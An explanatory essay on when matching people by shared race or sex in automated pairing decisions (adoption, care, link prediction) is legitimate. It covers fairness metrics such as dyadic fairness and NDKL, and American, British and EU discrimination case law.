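# Matching People by Race or Sex in Automated Decisions: When It Is Legitimate

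## What a group-match feature is

Some decisions concern two people. An adoption agency decides whether a particular child should live with a particular family, a home-care company decides which worker visits which client, and a bank decides which loan officer handles a borrower's application. Many organisations use software to score each possible pair, and staff start from the pairs that score highest. The score may use a match feature, which is an input to the decision that records whether the two people share a protected attribute. Protected attributes are the characteristics on which the law restricts decisions, such as race, sex, religion and national origin.

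A tool that ranks waiting families for a child in foster care might give a family points for experience with the child's medical needs and for living near the child's school, and ten more if the family is the same race as the child. (Congress sharply restricted this use of race in American adoptions in 1996, but the example shows the mechanism.) A Black family gets the ten points when the child is Black but not when the child is white, and the reverse is true for a white family. By contrast, a tool that adds ten points to every white family favours white families whichever child is waiting. The match rule doesn't specify a favoured race, and its wording doesn't show which group will benefit more. That depends on the counterpart pool, meaning the people on the other side who could be paired with a given person. For the child, the pool is the waiting families.

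A match feature also discards detail. With two racial groups there are four kinds of pairing between child and family, and the feature reduces them to "same" and "different". The same problem arises in link prediction, the task of predicting which people in a network will form a tie, as when a social network suggests friends. A common test there, dyadic fairness, requires a predicted link to be equally likely for same-group and different-group pairs. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) showed that a system can pass this test and still serve particular groups badly, since plentiful links within one group can offset scarce links within another. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), which set out to reproduce those results, reached the same conclusion across several settings.

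### Four ways a match gets into a decision

A designer may write a group-match feature into a system, as with the ten points above. American adoption agencies did much the same by hand long before they had software. Howe (2000), in *Adoption, Race, and the Constitution*, recounts that state law and agency practice tried to mirror biology, and that agencies presumed placement with parents of the child's own race to be in the child's best interests. A written-in match is the easiest kind to find, because someone chose its weight and an auditor can ask that person why.

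Software can also learn to use a group match that nobody programmed. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its past admission files. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Those decisions concerned single applicants, but a program can learn a bias about pairs in the same way. If caseworkers mostly placed children with families of the same race, a program trained on their placements, with each person's race in the data, will score same-race pairs higher even if its code contains no same-race rule.

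The learned pattern may start from homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) distinguishes choice homophily, which comes from people's own preferences, from induced homophily, which a recommender's suggestions add. A single snapshot of a network is not enough to tell them apart. An organisation that finds many same-group pairs in its records therefore does not yet know how much of the pattern comes from people's preferences and how much from its own earlier recommendations.

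A user may ask for the match, as families can through the Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange, a state service that suggests families for children who are hard to place. *The Pennsylvania Adoption Exchange Improves Its Matching Process* (Slaugh, Akan and colleagues, 2019) describes the service's scoring tool, which compares 78 attributes of the child with the answers each family gave on a registration form. Important items carry 100 points and others 10 or 1. A family's score is the points it earns divided by the points available for that child. In the paper's example, 425 points are available for a white girl of thirteen, including 100 each for race, age and gender. The family earns the 100 points for race because it had marked white children as preferred, and it finishes with 384 points, or about 90 per cent.

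The family's own race plays no part in this calculation. The tool compares the child's race with the family's stated wish, so it works as a match feature only so far as families ask for children of their own race. A flip test checks whether a decision changes when one person's protected attribute is changed and everything else is held fixed. If the family's race is changed, the score stays the same. If the girl's race is changed from white to Black, the same family drops to 284 points, or about 67 per cent, because it had marked Black children as not preferred. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, stress that nobody can usefully ask a human decision-maker this kind of question, because people may not know why they made a choice, whereas anyone with access to a program can rerun it with one input changed.

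It also matters who does the searching. *Search and Matching for Adoption from Foster Care* (2021) compares a system in which caseworkers search for families with one in which families search for children, and warns that when caseworkers search, their personal biases about which families are suitable may influence the match. A preference for same-race families may therefore come from the family, the caseworker or the child, and the score alone does not show whose it is.

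The last route is a proxy, meaning a permitted input, such as neighbourhood or language, that carries information about a protected attribute. Pennsylvania's redesigned tool lets staff state a preference for families in certain counties, so that a child can keep ties to relatives and community. This aim is sensible and doesn't mention race, but where counties differ in racial make-up, preferring the child's home county will also raise the number of same-race placements. The flip test misses this because it changes the race but keeps the county the same.

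### Excluding, ranking and breaking ties

However a match enters a decision, it can have more or less influence. It can exclude candidates, so that no family of a different race is considered. It can add points to a candidate's ranking, which other qualities may outweigh. Or it can only break ties between candidates who are otherwise equal.

Adoption practice has mixed these. CYP Now's *Family Finding and Matching in Adoption* reports a survey by Elaine Farmer and Cherilyn Dance of 74 local authorities and 16 voluntary adoption agencies in England and Wales. Thirty-seven per cent of adoption managers said a family of the child's own ethnicity was an absolute priority. Two thirds said they would look beyond ethnically matched families if none appeared within a reasonable period. The second policy is a bar with a time limit, and its severity depends on how long a "reasonable period" is for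 a waiting child.

Ranking can also have the same effect as excluding. The Pennsylvania tool excludes nobody on race, but it gives a caseworker only five to ten families. A family that loses 100 of 425 points may rank twentieth, in which case nobody considers it.

The difficulty with tie-breaks is that ties may be common. When Slaugh and colleagues tried the Pennsylvania scoring without adjustment, only 7.7 per cent of families were among the top matches for any child. To spread recommendations more widely, they altered the score to reward narrow preferences on race, age and gender, and the number of families with at least one match rose by 41 per cent. But under the altered score, a family open only to white children outranks an equally suitable family open to children of any race when the child is white.

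College admissions show how even a late, apparently modest use of race can disadvantage some applicants. In the final stage of Harvard's process, known as the "lop", staff cut the last few names using a list that showed four facts about each applicant, one of them race. In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and rejected the argument that a plus for some applicants is never a minus for others. Places were limited, so a benefit to one applicant came at another's expense. The same holds when several families are waiting and only one can be matched with a child.

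### The legal tests and whom they bind

Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in the United Kingdom and the European Union, means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. An openly racial rule is the clearest example, but a neutral-looking rule also counts if someone adopted it to hold a group back. The ban applies even when there is a good business reason. Kleinberg and colleagues note that it covers an employer who prefers men only because customers do, and one who relies on accurate statistics about women.

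Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in UK and EU law, occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of an employer that hires only people at least six feet tall for its stockroom. If applicants show that the rule excludes far more women than men, the employer must show that the job requires it. Even then, the applicants can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, such as step stools.

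Strict scrutiny is the test American courts apply when a government classifies people by race. The government must show that the classification serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that it is necessary to serve that interest. Few racial classifications pass this test. Courts apply a less demanding test to classifications by sex.

Which of these applies depends on who is making the decision.

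| Who decides | Main federal law | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution | Yes; racial classifications face strict scrutiny | No |
| Recipients of federal money, private ones included | Title VI of the Civil Rights Act 1964 (race, colour, national origin) | Yes; same standard as for government | No private lawsuits; several agencies have ended their own rules |
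| Employers | Title VII of the same Act (also sex and religion) | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Yes, in the statute since 1991 |
| Lenders | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (also sex, marital status, age and others) | Yes | In dispute; the federal regulator dropped it in July 2026 |

Title VI covers private adoption agencies, hospitals and universities that take federal money, as they often do. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that the Supreme Court confirmed in the Harvard case that such institutions face the same standard as the state. Title VI does not cover sex, however, so the law can treat a private agency that matches by sex very differently from one that matches by race.

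Disparate impact has lost much of its federal support since 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give it low priority. The Department of Justice (2025) then removed it from its Title VI regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services, which funds state foster care and adoption programmes, did the same on 23 July 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's equivalent rule for lenders had taken effect two days earlier, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). In employment, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the agency enforcing Title VII was close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* notes that disparate impact survives in Title VII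 itself, in state and local law, and as evidence that a decision-maker meant to discriminate.

These changes matter little for a written-in match, because the rule uses race openly and any objection to it would be a disparate-treatment claim. They matter much more for proxies. A family that loses out because of a preference for nearby counties may have no claim of intentional discrimination unless it can show that someone chose the preference for its racial effect. The law on how to show this is unsettled. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a suit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, who say the district designed a race-neutral policy to reduce the number of Asian American pupils at four selective schools. The justices will decide whether a group in that position must prove that the policy harmed it disproportionately before it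 can prove intent.

### What the two sides claim

Defenders of matching say it serves the people matched. They argue that a Black child gains from parents who can prepare the child for racism and keep up ties to a Black community, and that an agency that ignores this neglects something the child needs. Some courts have accepted a version of this argument. Howe cites a 1983 District of Columbia Court of Appeals decision that allowed a judge to consider how each would-be parent's race is likely to affect the child's development. Defenders add that a match rule treats every group alike, since it gives white, Black and Asian children the same preference for families of their own race.

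Opponents answer that a rule still sorts people by race even if it sorts everyone that way. In the Harvard case, the Supreme Court wrote that "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." It also recalled that American courts tried for half a century to make separate facilities equal before giving up. Opponents also object to the assumption that people of the same race share a culture or an outlook, and they fear that institutions that pair people by race teach them to expect such pairing. The distinction between choice and induced homophily makes that fear concrete, because a recommender's suggestions can strengthen the preference that seemed to justify them.

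Black children stayed in foster care longer than others, and agencies had too few approved Black families for them. Opponents of racial matching in adoption took this as proof that the preference harmed the children it was supposed to help. Defenders of matching, Howe reports, called that argument a smokescreen. They pointed to the systemic barriers facing Black families and to white applicants who stood to gain a new supply of infants once agencies ignored race. Better data on waiting times and on how children fare could narrow part of this disagreement. The rest is about whether a public body may act on race at all, even when doing so helps.

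Neither position fits every case equally well. A woman who asks for a female carer to help her wash and a care company that sends no Black carers to white clients because some of them complain are both using a match on a protected attribute, but the cases differ in who benefits and who asked. Cases also differ in what the match does, since a bar on all different-race families restricts the choice of family more than a tie-break does. The stage matters too. A drive to recruit more Black adoptive families comes before any child has a shortlist, while a race score on the shortlist directly affects which family a caseworker calls. The question is which uses of a match feature are legitimate, for whose benefit, at whose request and at what stage of the decision.

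## How a match rule changes who gets what

A match feature can change a person's chances without putting any weight on that person's race alone. A little algebra shows how. Let a be the child's group and b the family's group, and let M be the match feature, so that M = 1 when a = b and M = 0 otherwise. With only two groups, code one as +1 and the other as −1. The product ab is then +1 for every same-group pair and −1 for every different-group pair, which gives:

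M = (1 + ab)/2

One formula can reproduce any set of scores for the four pairings of child and family:

score = c + w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab

Here c is a constant, w₁ is the weight on the child's race, w₂ is the weight on the family's race, and w₃ is the weight on the product of the two. The ten-point bonus in the foster-care example is 10M, which equals 5 + 5ab, so w₁ and w₂ are both zero and w₃ is 5. An auditor who checks only the weights on the child's race and the family's race will find that both are zero, even though a racial match adds ten points to the score.

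### Which models can learn a match

An additive model leaves out the last term. It adds one amount for the child's group to another for the family's group, so it cannot follow a match rule, whatever its weights. Each group appears once as the child and once as the family in the two same-group pairings, and again in the two different-group pairings, so the two sets of pairings must have the same total score. A ten-point match bonus would require the same-group total to be twenty points higher. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, has the same limit because it also adds up weights before converting the total into a probability. To make such a model use a match, an analyst has to supply the product ab as an extra input, known as an interaction term, which anyone reading the model can see.

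More flexible models don't need this help if they have both people's race. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, can split them by the child's race, then by the family's, and give a different score at the end of each of the four branches. A neural network needs only two internal units. One outputs a + b when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, the other does the same with −(a + b), and half their total equals M.

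Dot-product recommenders, which many social networks use, can favour same-race pairs without having race as an input. They describe each person by a list of numbers called an embedding, and score a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If one entry tends to be positive for one group and negative for the other, its contribution behaves like ab. *On Dyadic Fairness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that the gap between average same-group and different-group scores in such a model is at most a constant times the distance between the two groups' average embeddings. For a plain dot product and two groups of equal size, the paper's algebra makes the gap exactly half the square of that distance. A square is never negative, so a model of this kind can favour same-group pairs on average but not different-group pairs.

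How differently a link predictor treats same-group and different-group pairs depends mostly on the network it learns from. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (Marey, Perez and colleagues, 2026) tested three common types of link predictor on artificial networks modelled on political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorship, with 1,024 networks for each setting. Newcomers to these networks were more likely to link to well-connected members, with a bonus for members of their own group, so the rule for growing the networks in effect included a match feature. Network structure accounted for at least 99 per cent of the variation in the gap between same-group and different-group predictions. Homophily, the tendency to link within one's own group, provided 81 to 97 per cent of that explanatory power on its own. The networks were artificial and had only two groups, but the pattern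 held for all three types of predictor.

### The counterpart pool decides who benefits

Suppose an agency considers pairs one at a time and approves 60 per cent of same-race pairs and 40 per cent of different-race pairs. If the family put forward for a child comes at random from the pool, the child's chance of a match equals the share of the pool that belongs to the child's own group. Call that share p. The child's chance of approval is then:

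0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

In a pool that is half white and half Black, p is 0.5 for every child, so both groups have a 50 per cent chance of approval. An auditor who compares approval rates for Black and white children will find no difference, although race affected the odds for every pair. The flip test would expose the rule because it tests a single pair.

If the pool is instead 80 per cent white and 20 per cent Black, the same rule gives white children a 56 per cent chance of approval and Black children a 44 per cent chance. The ratio is 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold that American agencies have used as a rough warning sign of disparate impact in hiring. The gap between the groups is always the match advantage (here 20 percentage points) multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the larger group's share, so it grows steadily as the pool becomes more lopsided. With these approval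 rates, the ratio falls below four-fifths once the larger group makes up about 78 per cent of the pool.

The same holds with more than two groups. If the pool divides 60, 20, 15 and 5 per cent among four groups, children in those groups have approval chances of 52, 44, 43 and 41 per cent respectively. The smallest group has the lowest chance, whichever group that is.

This makes it hard to state the effect of a single piece of software in general. In a second city, where 80 per cent of families are Black, the same rule favours Black children by 12 points. If both cities have equal numbers of Black and white children, an auditor who combines their records will again get 50 per cent for each group. The rule can also affect children and families differently in the same city, because a family's chance of a match depends on the mix of waiting children. If half the children are white and half are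 Black, white and Black families both have a 50 per cent approval rate, even where 80 per cent of families are white and the rates are 56 per cent for white children and 44 per cent for Black children.

These figures treat each pair separately and ignore that approving one pair can use up a place another needs. When places are scarce, the effect can be larger. For example, an agency might have 50 white and 50 Black children to place, with 80 white and 20 Black families who can each take one child. With no race rule, every child could have a home. If the agency only allows same-race placements, it can place all 50 white children but only 20 of the Black children. That leaves 30 Black children waiting while 30 white families have no child. A same-race bonus that other qualities can outweigh would do less harm, and how much less would depend on how often those qualities decided the placement.

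### Dyadic fairness

An auditor can also compare pairs instead of people. Dyadic fairness, the test introduced earlier, does this. Li and colleagues wrote it as:

Pr(g(u,v) | S(u) = S(v)) = Pr(g(u,v) | S(u) ≠ S(v))

g(u,v) is the score the model gives to the pair u and v, and S(u) is u's group. The equation concerns the whole distribution of scores, but researchers usually compare only the two averages. In the worked example these are 60 and 40 per cent, so the gap is 20 points whatever the makeup of the pool. This comparison detects the even-handed match rule that the comparison of Black and white children missed. *Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport* (2022) instead uses a ratio called dyadic disparate impact, in which 1 means equal treatment. In the example, the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67.

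Li and colleagues wanted to stop recommenders from gradually separating religious or ethnic groups. Their remedy relied on graph neural networks, which build each person's embedding partly by averaging over that person's contacts. When enough links connect two groups, this averaging brings the groups' embeddings closer together. In an eight-person example, one round of averaging cut the distance between the groups from 20 to 12.3. This can fail when there are too few or too many links between the groups.

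The FairAdj algorithm alternates between two tasks. It trains the model to predict links accurately, then adjusts the weights on existing links to reduce the squared difference between average same-group and different-group scores. It can't add new links, and the weights on each person's links must still sum to one. On a university friendship network of 4,018 people, with gender as the protected attribute, the gap fell from 2.24 points to 1.53. The model's score for ranking real links above false ones fell only slightly, from 87.6 to 87.0 out of 100. This was a fairly easy case, though, because two people of the same gender were only 1.19 times as likely to be friends as two people of different genders.

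A system can pass the test and still serve one kind of pair better than the other. ICLR Blog Track's *On Dyadic Fairness* (2022), a commentary on the paper, describes a model that predicts same-group links accurately and guesses different-group links at random. The model passes if it predicts both kinds of link at the same rate. The commentary also objects to the goal itself in some settings, because people from marginalised groups who feel isolated often go online to find others who share their identity, and a recommender that satisfied dyadic fairness would work against them. Any match feature that changes scores fails the test, even one that the people concerned asked for. A failed test therefore shows that matching is happening, but not whether it is wrong.

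### Four kinds of pair

Dyadic fairness also pools all same-group pairs, the weakness that Mattos and colleagues identified. Links in their networks have no direction, so two groups give three kinds of pair. Matching children with families gives four, because a child and a family have different roles. *k-hop Fairness* (2026) uses a directional measure that would suit this case, since it records one group's exposure to another separately from the reverse.

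The table shows approval rates, in per cent, under four invented rules. In this example, there are equal numbers of Black and white children and equal numbers of Black and white families.

| Rule | White child, white family | White child, Black family | Black child, white family | Black child, Black family | White v Black children | White v Black families | Same v different race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
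| Even-handed match | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 50 v 50 | 50 v 50 | 60 v 40 |
| Favours white families | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 50 v 50 | 60 v 40 | 50 v 50 |
| Favours white people on both sides | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 60 v 40 | 60 v 40 | 50 v 50 |
| Matches white children only | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 v 50 | 60 v 40 | 60 v 40 |

The third rule is the case Mattos and colleagues had in mind. Under it, an all-white pair has a 70 per cent chance and an all-Black pair has a 30 per cent chance, yet the averages for same-race and different-race pairs are the same. The second rule passes both the comparison of same-race with different-race pairs and the comparison of children, so an auditor would notice it only by comparing families. An auditor who made only those two comparisons could not tell the first rule from the last, although the last does nothing for Black children who would like a Black family.

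These gaps arise because, in a balanced pool, each comparison measures only one weight in the earlier formula. Comparing children measures w₁, comparing families measures w₂, and comparing same-race with different-race pairs measures w₃. With two groups, doing all three would reveal any difference among the four kinds of pair. With three or more, that isn't enough, and the auditor has to list the approval rate for every kind of pair. For small groups, some of those rates will rest on very few cases.

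The same system can score very differently on these comparisons. *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) tested a standard graph neural network on scientific papers linked by citations, treating each paper's topic as if it were a protected attribute. The gap was 53.5 points between same-topic and different-topic pairs, 13.6 points between the topics with the highest and lowest rates, and 88.3 points between the most and least favoured kinds of pair. The paper also tested a method called FairAdj on the same data. In its stronger setting, FairAdj cut the first gap to 32.3 points but raised the second to 23.0, so a repair aimed at one comparison made another worse. Papers have good reasons to cite their own field, so we can learn little about discrimination between people from the size of these gaps. But the disagreement between the measures would matter just as much if the pairs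 were children and families.

### Who appears at the top of the list

Who gets what depends on more than approval rates when software produces a ranked list, as in Pennsylvania, and caseworkers see only the top of it. Mattos and colleagues describe three top-ten lists drawn from a network in which half the links join two people from one group, 30 per cent join two people from the other and 20 per cent join one person from each. The first list has too many pairs from the favoured group. The second has the right proportions but puts the same-group pairs at the top. The third has the right proportions and mixes the pairs throughout. All three can have the same dyadic fairness score.

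To tell them apart, the researchers used a measure called NDKL:

NDKL = (1/Z) Σₖ D(π̂ₖ ‖ π) / log₂(k + 1)

At each position k, the score measures the distance D between the mix of pair types in the list so far, π̂ₖ, and a target mix, π. The distance is zero when the two mixes are the same. Dividing by log₂(k + 1) gives the top of the list the most weight, so the first position has a weight of 1, the third a half and the seventh a third. Z rescales the sum of these weighted distances. A score of zero means that the list matches the target mix at every position.

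The researchers compared existing methods on six networks. In one, a network of credit relationships with age as the protected attribute, 86 per cent of links joined two people in one age group and 2 per cent joined two people in the other. On this network, an earlier fairness method called GraphAIR had an NDKL of 0.67 despite a seemingly perfect dyadic gap of 0.00. The researchers' method, MORAL, had an NDKL of 0.01. All of the top thousand predictions from each method were correct. MORAL trains a separate model for each kind of pair, then fills the list one place at a time, each time picking the kind of pair that brings the mix so far closest to the target.

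*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, the replication, found two mistakes in the code that Mattos and colleagues had released. The code calculated the target mix from individuals' groups instead of from pairs, and the dyadic gap from the group of only one person in each pair. The main claims held up after both mistakes were corrected. When the replicators split age into ten bands, which makes 55 kinds of pair, the dyadic gap stayed near zero while NDKL rose steadily. But MORAL's lead over other methods shrank. DetConstSort, an older re-ranking method, had almost no correct predictions on four of the six networks in the original paper, but in the replication it matched MORAL's accuracy everywhere and came close to it on NDKL. Marey and colleagues also found that MORAL lost accuracy needlessly on their co-authorship networks, because each of its models learns from only some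 of the links.

The choice of target matters more than the method. Mattos and colleagues use the mix of pairs already in the network, and the replication warns that this only stops a system from making an existing bias worse. If caseworkers have mostly made same-race placements, a tool that keeps the same proportions will score close to zero on NDKL, and an auditor will see nothing wrong. Another possible target is the mix that random pairing would produce. With equal numbers of Black and white children and a pool of families that is 80 per cent white, half of random pairs would be same-race, so a list of almost all same-race pairs would score badly. That target has a weakness too, because it counts a same-race placement that a child asked for as a departure from fairness.

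## Whether an even-handed match rule is disparate treatment

In a pool split evenly between Black and white families, a same-race bonus leaves Black and white children with the same chance of a home. Defenders of matching base their best legal argument on cases like this one. They say a rule that burdens every race equally treats nobody worse because of race. American courts first considered this equal-application argument in cases about criminal laws that imposed a racial match rule on couples and punished violations with prison.

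### Equal punishment for both partners

The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the argument in *Pace v. Alabama* (1883). Alabama fined couples who lived together outside marriage at least $100 for a first conviction, and a court could add up to six months in jail or at hard labour. If one partner was white and the other Black, the sentence was two to seven years in prison. Tony Pace, a Black man, and Mary Cox, a white woman, got two years each. Justice Stephen Field agreed with Pace's lawyer that a state may not punish one race more than another for the same offence. But he held that Alabama had created two offences, and that the more serious one could only be committed by a couple of different races and carried the same sentence for both partners. He concluded that the discrimination was "directed against the offence designated" and not against people of any particular colour.

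Field compared Pace with Cox, not with a white man living with Cox, who would have faced a fine and at most six months. Much of the later dispute over even-handed match rules is about which comparison counts.

*McLaughlin v. Florida* (1964) shifted the comparison to the couples a law leaves out. Florida made it a crime for an unmarried couple, one Black and one white, to habitually spend the night in the same room. Other unmarried couples could do so legally because Florida's general cohabitation laws required proof of sex. The state's highest court upheld the convictions on the authority of *Pace* alone. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them, reasoning that a court must ask not only whether a law treats everyone it covers alike, but also why the legislature covered these couples and left out the rest. Because the law drew a racial line, Florida had to show that the line was necessary to a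 permissible policy, a much harder test than showing that it was reasonable.

Florida said it was protecting sexual decency, but nobody had suggested that mixed couples were more likely than other couples to violate it. The state also argued that the law supported its ban on interracial marriage. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the ban was valid, and answered that the general laws against extramarital sex would support it just as well.

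Sixteen states still had such bans when the Court decided *Loving v. Virginia* (1967). Mildred Jeter, a Black woman, and Richard Loving, a white man, had married in the District of Columbia in 1958 and returned home to Virginia. A judge there sentenced them to a year in jail, but suspended the sentence on condition that they leave the state and not return together for 25 years. Virginia argued that its law did not discriminate because both spouses faced the same punishment, so courts needed to find only a rational basis for the law and should defer to the legislature on the disputed science on interracial marriage. The Court disagreed, holding that a law that sorts people by race carries a "very heavy burden of justification" even when it applies equally. It found that Virginia's law had no purpose apart from racial discrimination.

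Virginia's law was not even-handed, because it barred white people from marrying almost anyone who was not white but let Black and Asian people marry each other. It was like the rule in the earlier table that matches only white children, and the Court took this pattern as proof that the law's purpose was white supremacy. But the Court added in a footnote that the classifications would be unconstitutional even if the state had meant to protect the "integrity" of all races, so a defender of a truly even-handed rule cannot dismiss *Loving* on that ground. The case still differs in two ways. It concerned a criminal law, and it concerned marriage, which the Court also protected separately as a basic freedom.

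### Cellmates in California

*Johnson v. California* (2005), the closest of these cases to a modern matching system, had neither difference. Each time men entered a new prison, California officials paired them in two-person cells for up to 60 days. Race was the main factor, and the department admitted the chance of getting a cellmate of another race was close to zero. Officials also separated Japanese Americans from Chinese Americans, and Hispanic prisoners from Northern California from those from Southern California. They said the policy prevented violence by racial gangs. Yards and dining halls were integrated, and after the 60 days prisoners could choose their own cellmates.

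The department called the policy neutral because it burdened no group more than another. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, replied that racial classifications face strict scrutiny even when every race bears the same burden. She cited *Powers v. Ohio*, a 1991 jury selection case in which the Court had rejected the argument that lawyers could remove jurors by race because Black and white jurors ran the same risk of removal.

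O'Connor's reasons bear on any match rule. A court cannot tell a well-meant racial rule from a hostile one unless it makes the government justify both. Separating people by race may also increase the hostility it is supposed to contain. O'Connor cited a study of prison desegregation which found, over ten years, more violence between cellmates of the same race than between those of different races. That evidence is weaker if officials put calmer prisoners in the mixed cells, but it still undercuts the assumption that separation is obviously safer.

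The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the policy survived strict scrutiny, and noted that prisons are dangerous places where some racial classifications may be justified. Under *Johnson*, a government that matches people by race must justify doing so, and showing that the rule burdens every race equally is not enough.

### The flip test on a pair

The flip test shows why the equal-application argument fails for individuals even where it is correct for groups. For example, a foster-care tool might give a family 70 points for a child on everything except race, and add ten for a racial match. The left half of the table starts with a Black child and a white family and changes one person's race at a time, then both. The right half does the same with sex, for an employer who fires anyone in a same-sex relationship.

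| Step | Child and family | Score | Employee and partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pair | Black child, white family | 70 | Man with a man | Fired |
| Change the second person | Black child, Black family | 80 | Man with a woman | Kept |
| Change the first person | White child, white family | 80 | Woman with a man | Kept |
| Change both | White child, Black family | 70 | Woman with a woman | Fired |

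Changing the race of only the child or only the family always moves the score by ten points, whatever the make-up of the pool. In a balanced pool, the average score is still 75 for both races.

Changing the race or sex of both people at once never changes the score. In the formula from the previous section, the match depends on the product ab, which stays the same when a and b both change sign. The equal-application argument depends on changing both people at once. Virginia argued, in effect, that swapping the races of both Lovings would leave the punishment the same.

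A match bonus can change a score without changing the decision. A family that leads the list by fifteen points stays first with or without the ten-point bonus. In American law, race is then not a but-for cause of the decision, meaning a cause without which the outcome would have been different. The rule may still be unlawful in employment cases. Since 1991 Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination, has also let an employee win by proving that race or sex was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same choice anyway.

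### Same-sex partners

The right half of the table follows the reasoning of *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Gerald Bostock lost his job with a Georgia county soon after joining a gay softball league. Title VII bans discrimination because of an individual's sex and does not mention sexual orientation. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a majority of six, read "because of" as a but-for test, under which a court must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing. A rule against same-sex partners is therefore a match rule on sex that penalizes a match instead of rewarding it.

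The employers argued, as a defender of racial matching would, that they treated men and women alike because they would fire lesbians as readily as gay men. Gorsuch answered that the statute protects individuals, so an employer who fires Hannah for being too masculine and Bob for being too feminine breaks the law twice, even though it treats the two sexes equally. He relied on *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which an employer had charged women more for their pensions because women on average live longer. The statistics were accurate and the employer aimed to treat the sexes equally as groups, but the Court still found discrimination against each woman who paid more.

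They also pointed out that an employer could enforce such a rule without learning anyone's sex. Applicants could tick a box if they were gay or transgender, and a clerk could black out everything else. Gorsuch replied with the example of a form that has a single box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". A company that rejects everyone who ticks it discriminates, even though it does not know which applicants are Black. By the same reasoning, a software company would not fix the problem with match features by deleting each person's race and storing only a flag that reads "same" or "different", because no one can set the flag without using race.

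Last, the employers argued for the double flip. They said that turning Mr Bostock into a woman attracted to men changes his sexual orientation as well as his sex, so a fair test must also change the sex to which he is attracted. Gorsuch answered with an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. Under the double flip, a court would compare a woman turned down as a mechanic with a man who applied to be a secretary. The employer would refuse him too, so she would lose, even though nobody doubts that the policy is sex discrimination.

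Justice Samuel Alito's dissent disputes the choice of what to hold fixed. He compared the four employees in the table and noted that the two who lose their jobs are both attracted to their own sex, though they differ in their own sex and in the sex of the people they are attracted to. He argued that the employer's real objection was to attraction to one's own sex. Alito treats the match as a separate characteristic that Title VII leaves employers free to act on, while the majority treats it as a combination of two people's sexes. The flip test cannot settle this disagreement, because its result depends on whether a court changes one person's sex or both people's.

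For race, though, Alito reached the same result as the majority for a different reason. He agreed that firing someone for an interracial relationship is race discrimination, but said that the words of the statute alone do not easily explain why, since the employer applies the same rule to everyone. He relied instead on history, because bans on racial mixing were part of a system that ranked Black people below white people. A defender of benevolent matching might rely on that reasoning too, since a rule meant to help Black children has a different history. But Alito also noted that Title VII's exception for jobs that genuinely need a certain kind of worker covers sex, religion and national origin, but not race.

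### Losing out because of someone else's race

Associational discrimination is treating someone worse because of the protected attribute of a person they are connected with. The leading American employment case on race is *Holcomb v. Iona College* (2008), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. Craig Holcomb, a white assistant men's basketball coach at the college, had a Black wife. In 2004, after three losing seasons, the college dismissed him and a Black assistant coach. It kept the most junior assistant, a white man who was not in an interracial relationship. The college said it was overhauling a failing team. Holcomb testified that one of the four officials who made the decision had insulted his future wife in racist terms when asked about the wedding invitation. The official denied this.

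A lower court dismissed the case for lack of evidence linking such remarks to the firing. The appeals court revived it, and held for the first time that an employer may violate Title VII by acting against an employee because of the employee's association with a person of another race. It reasoned that an employer who disapproves of an interracial marriage discriminates because of the employee's own race, since the marriage is interracial partly because of that race. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Recognizes Title VII Association Claim* notes that the court regarded the marriage itself as placing Holcomb in a protected class. A jury still had to decide why the college fired him.

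Holcomb's evidence pointed to two motives, and the flip test distinguishes them. If the college objected to mixed couples, a Black coach with the same wife would have kept his job. If it wanted fewer Black people at its alumni events, as Holcomb also alleged, that coach would have done no better than Holcomb. In that case, only changing the wife's race would reveal the discrimination, which fits awkwardly with a statute about "such individual's race".

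UK and EU law avoid the difficulty. In *Coleman v Attridge Law* (2008) the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on direct discrimination protected a mother whose employer treated her worse because of her son's disability. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids less favourable treatment "because of a protected characteristic", without specifying whose. In the 2019 Mander judgment, an English court also found direct discrimination in adoption, against a British Indian couple.

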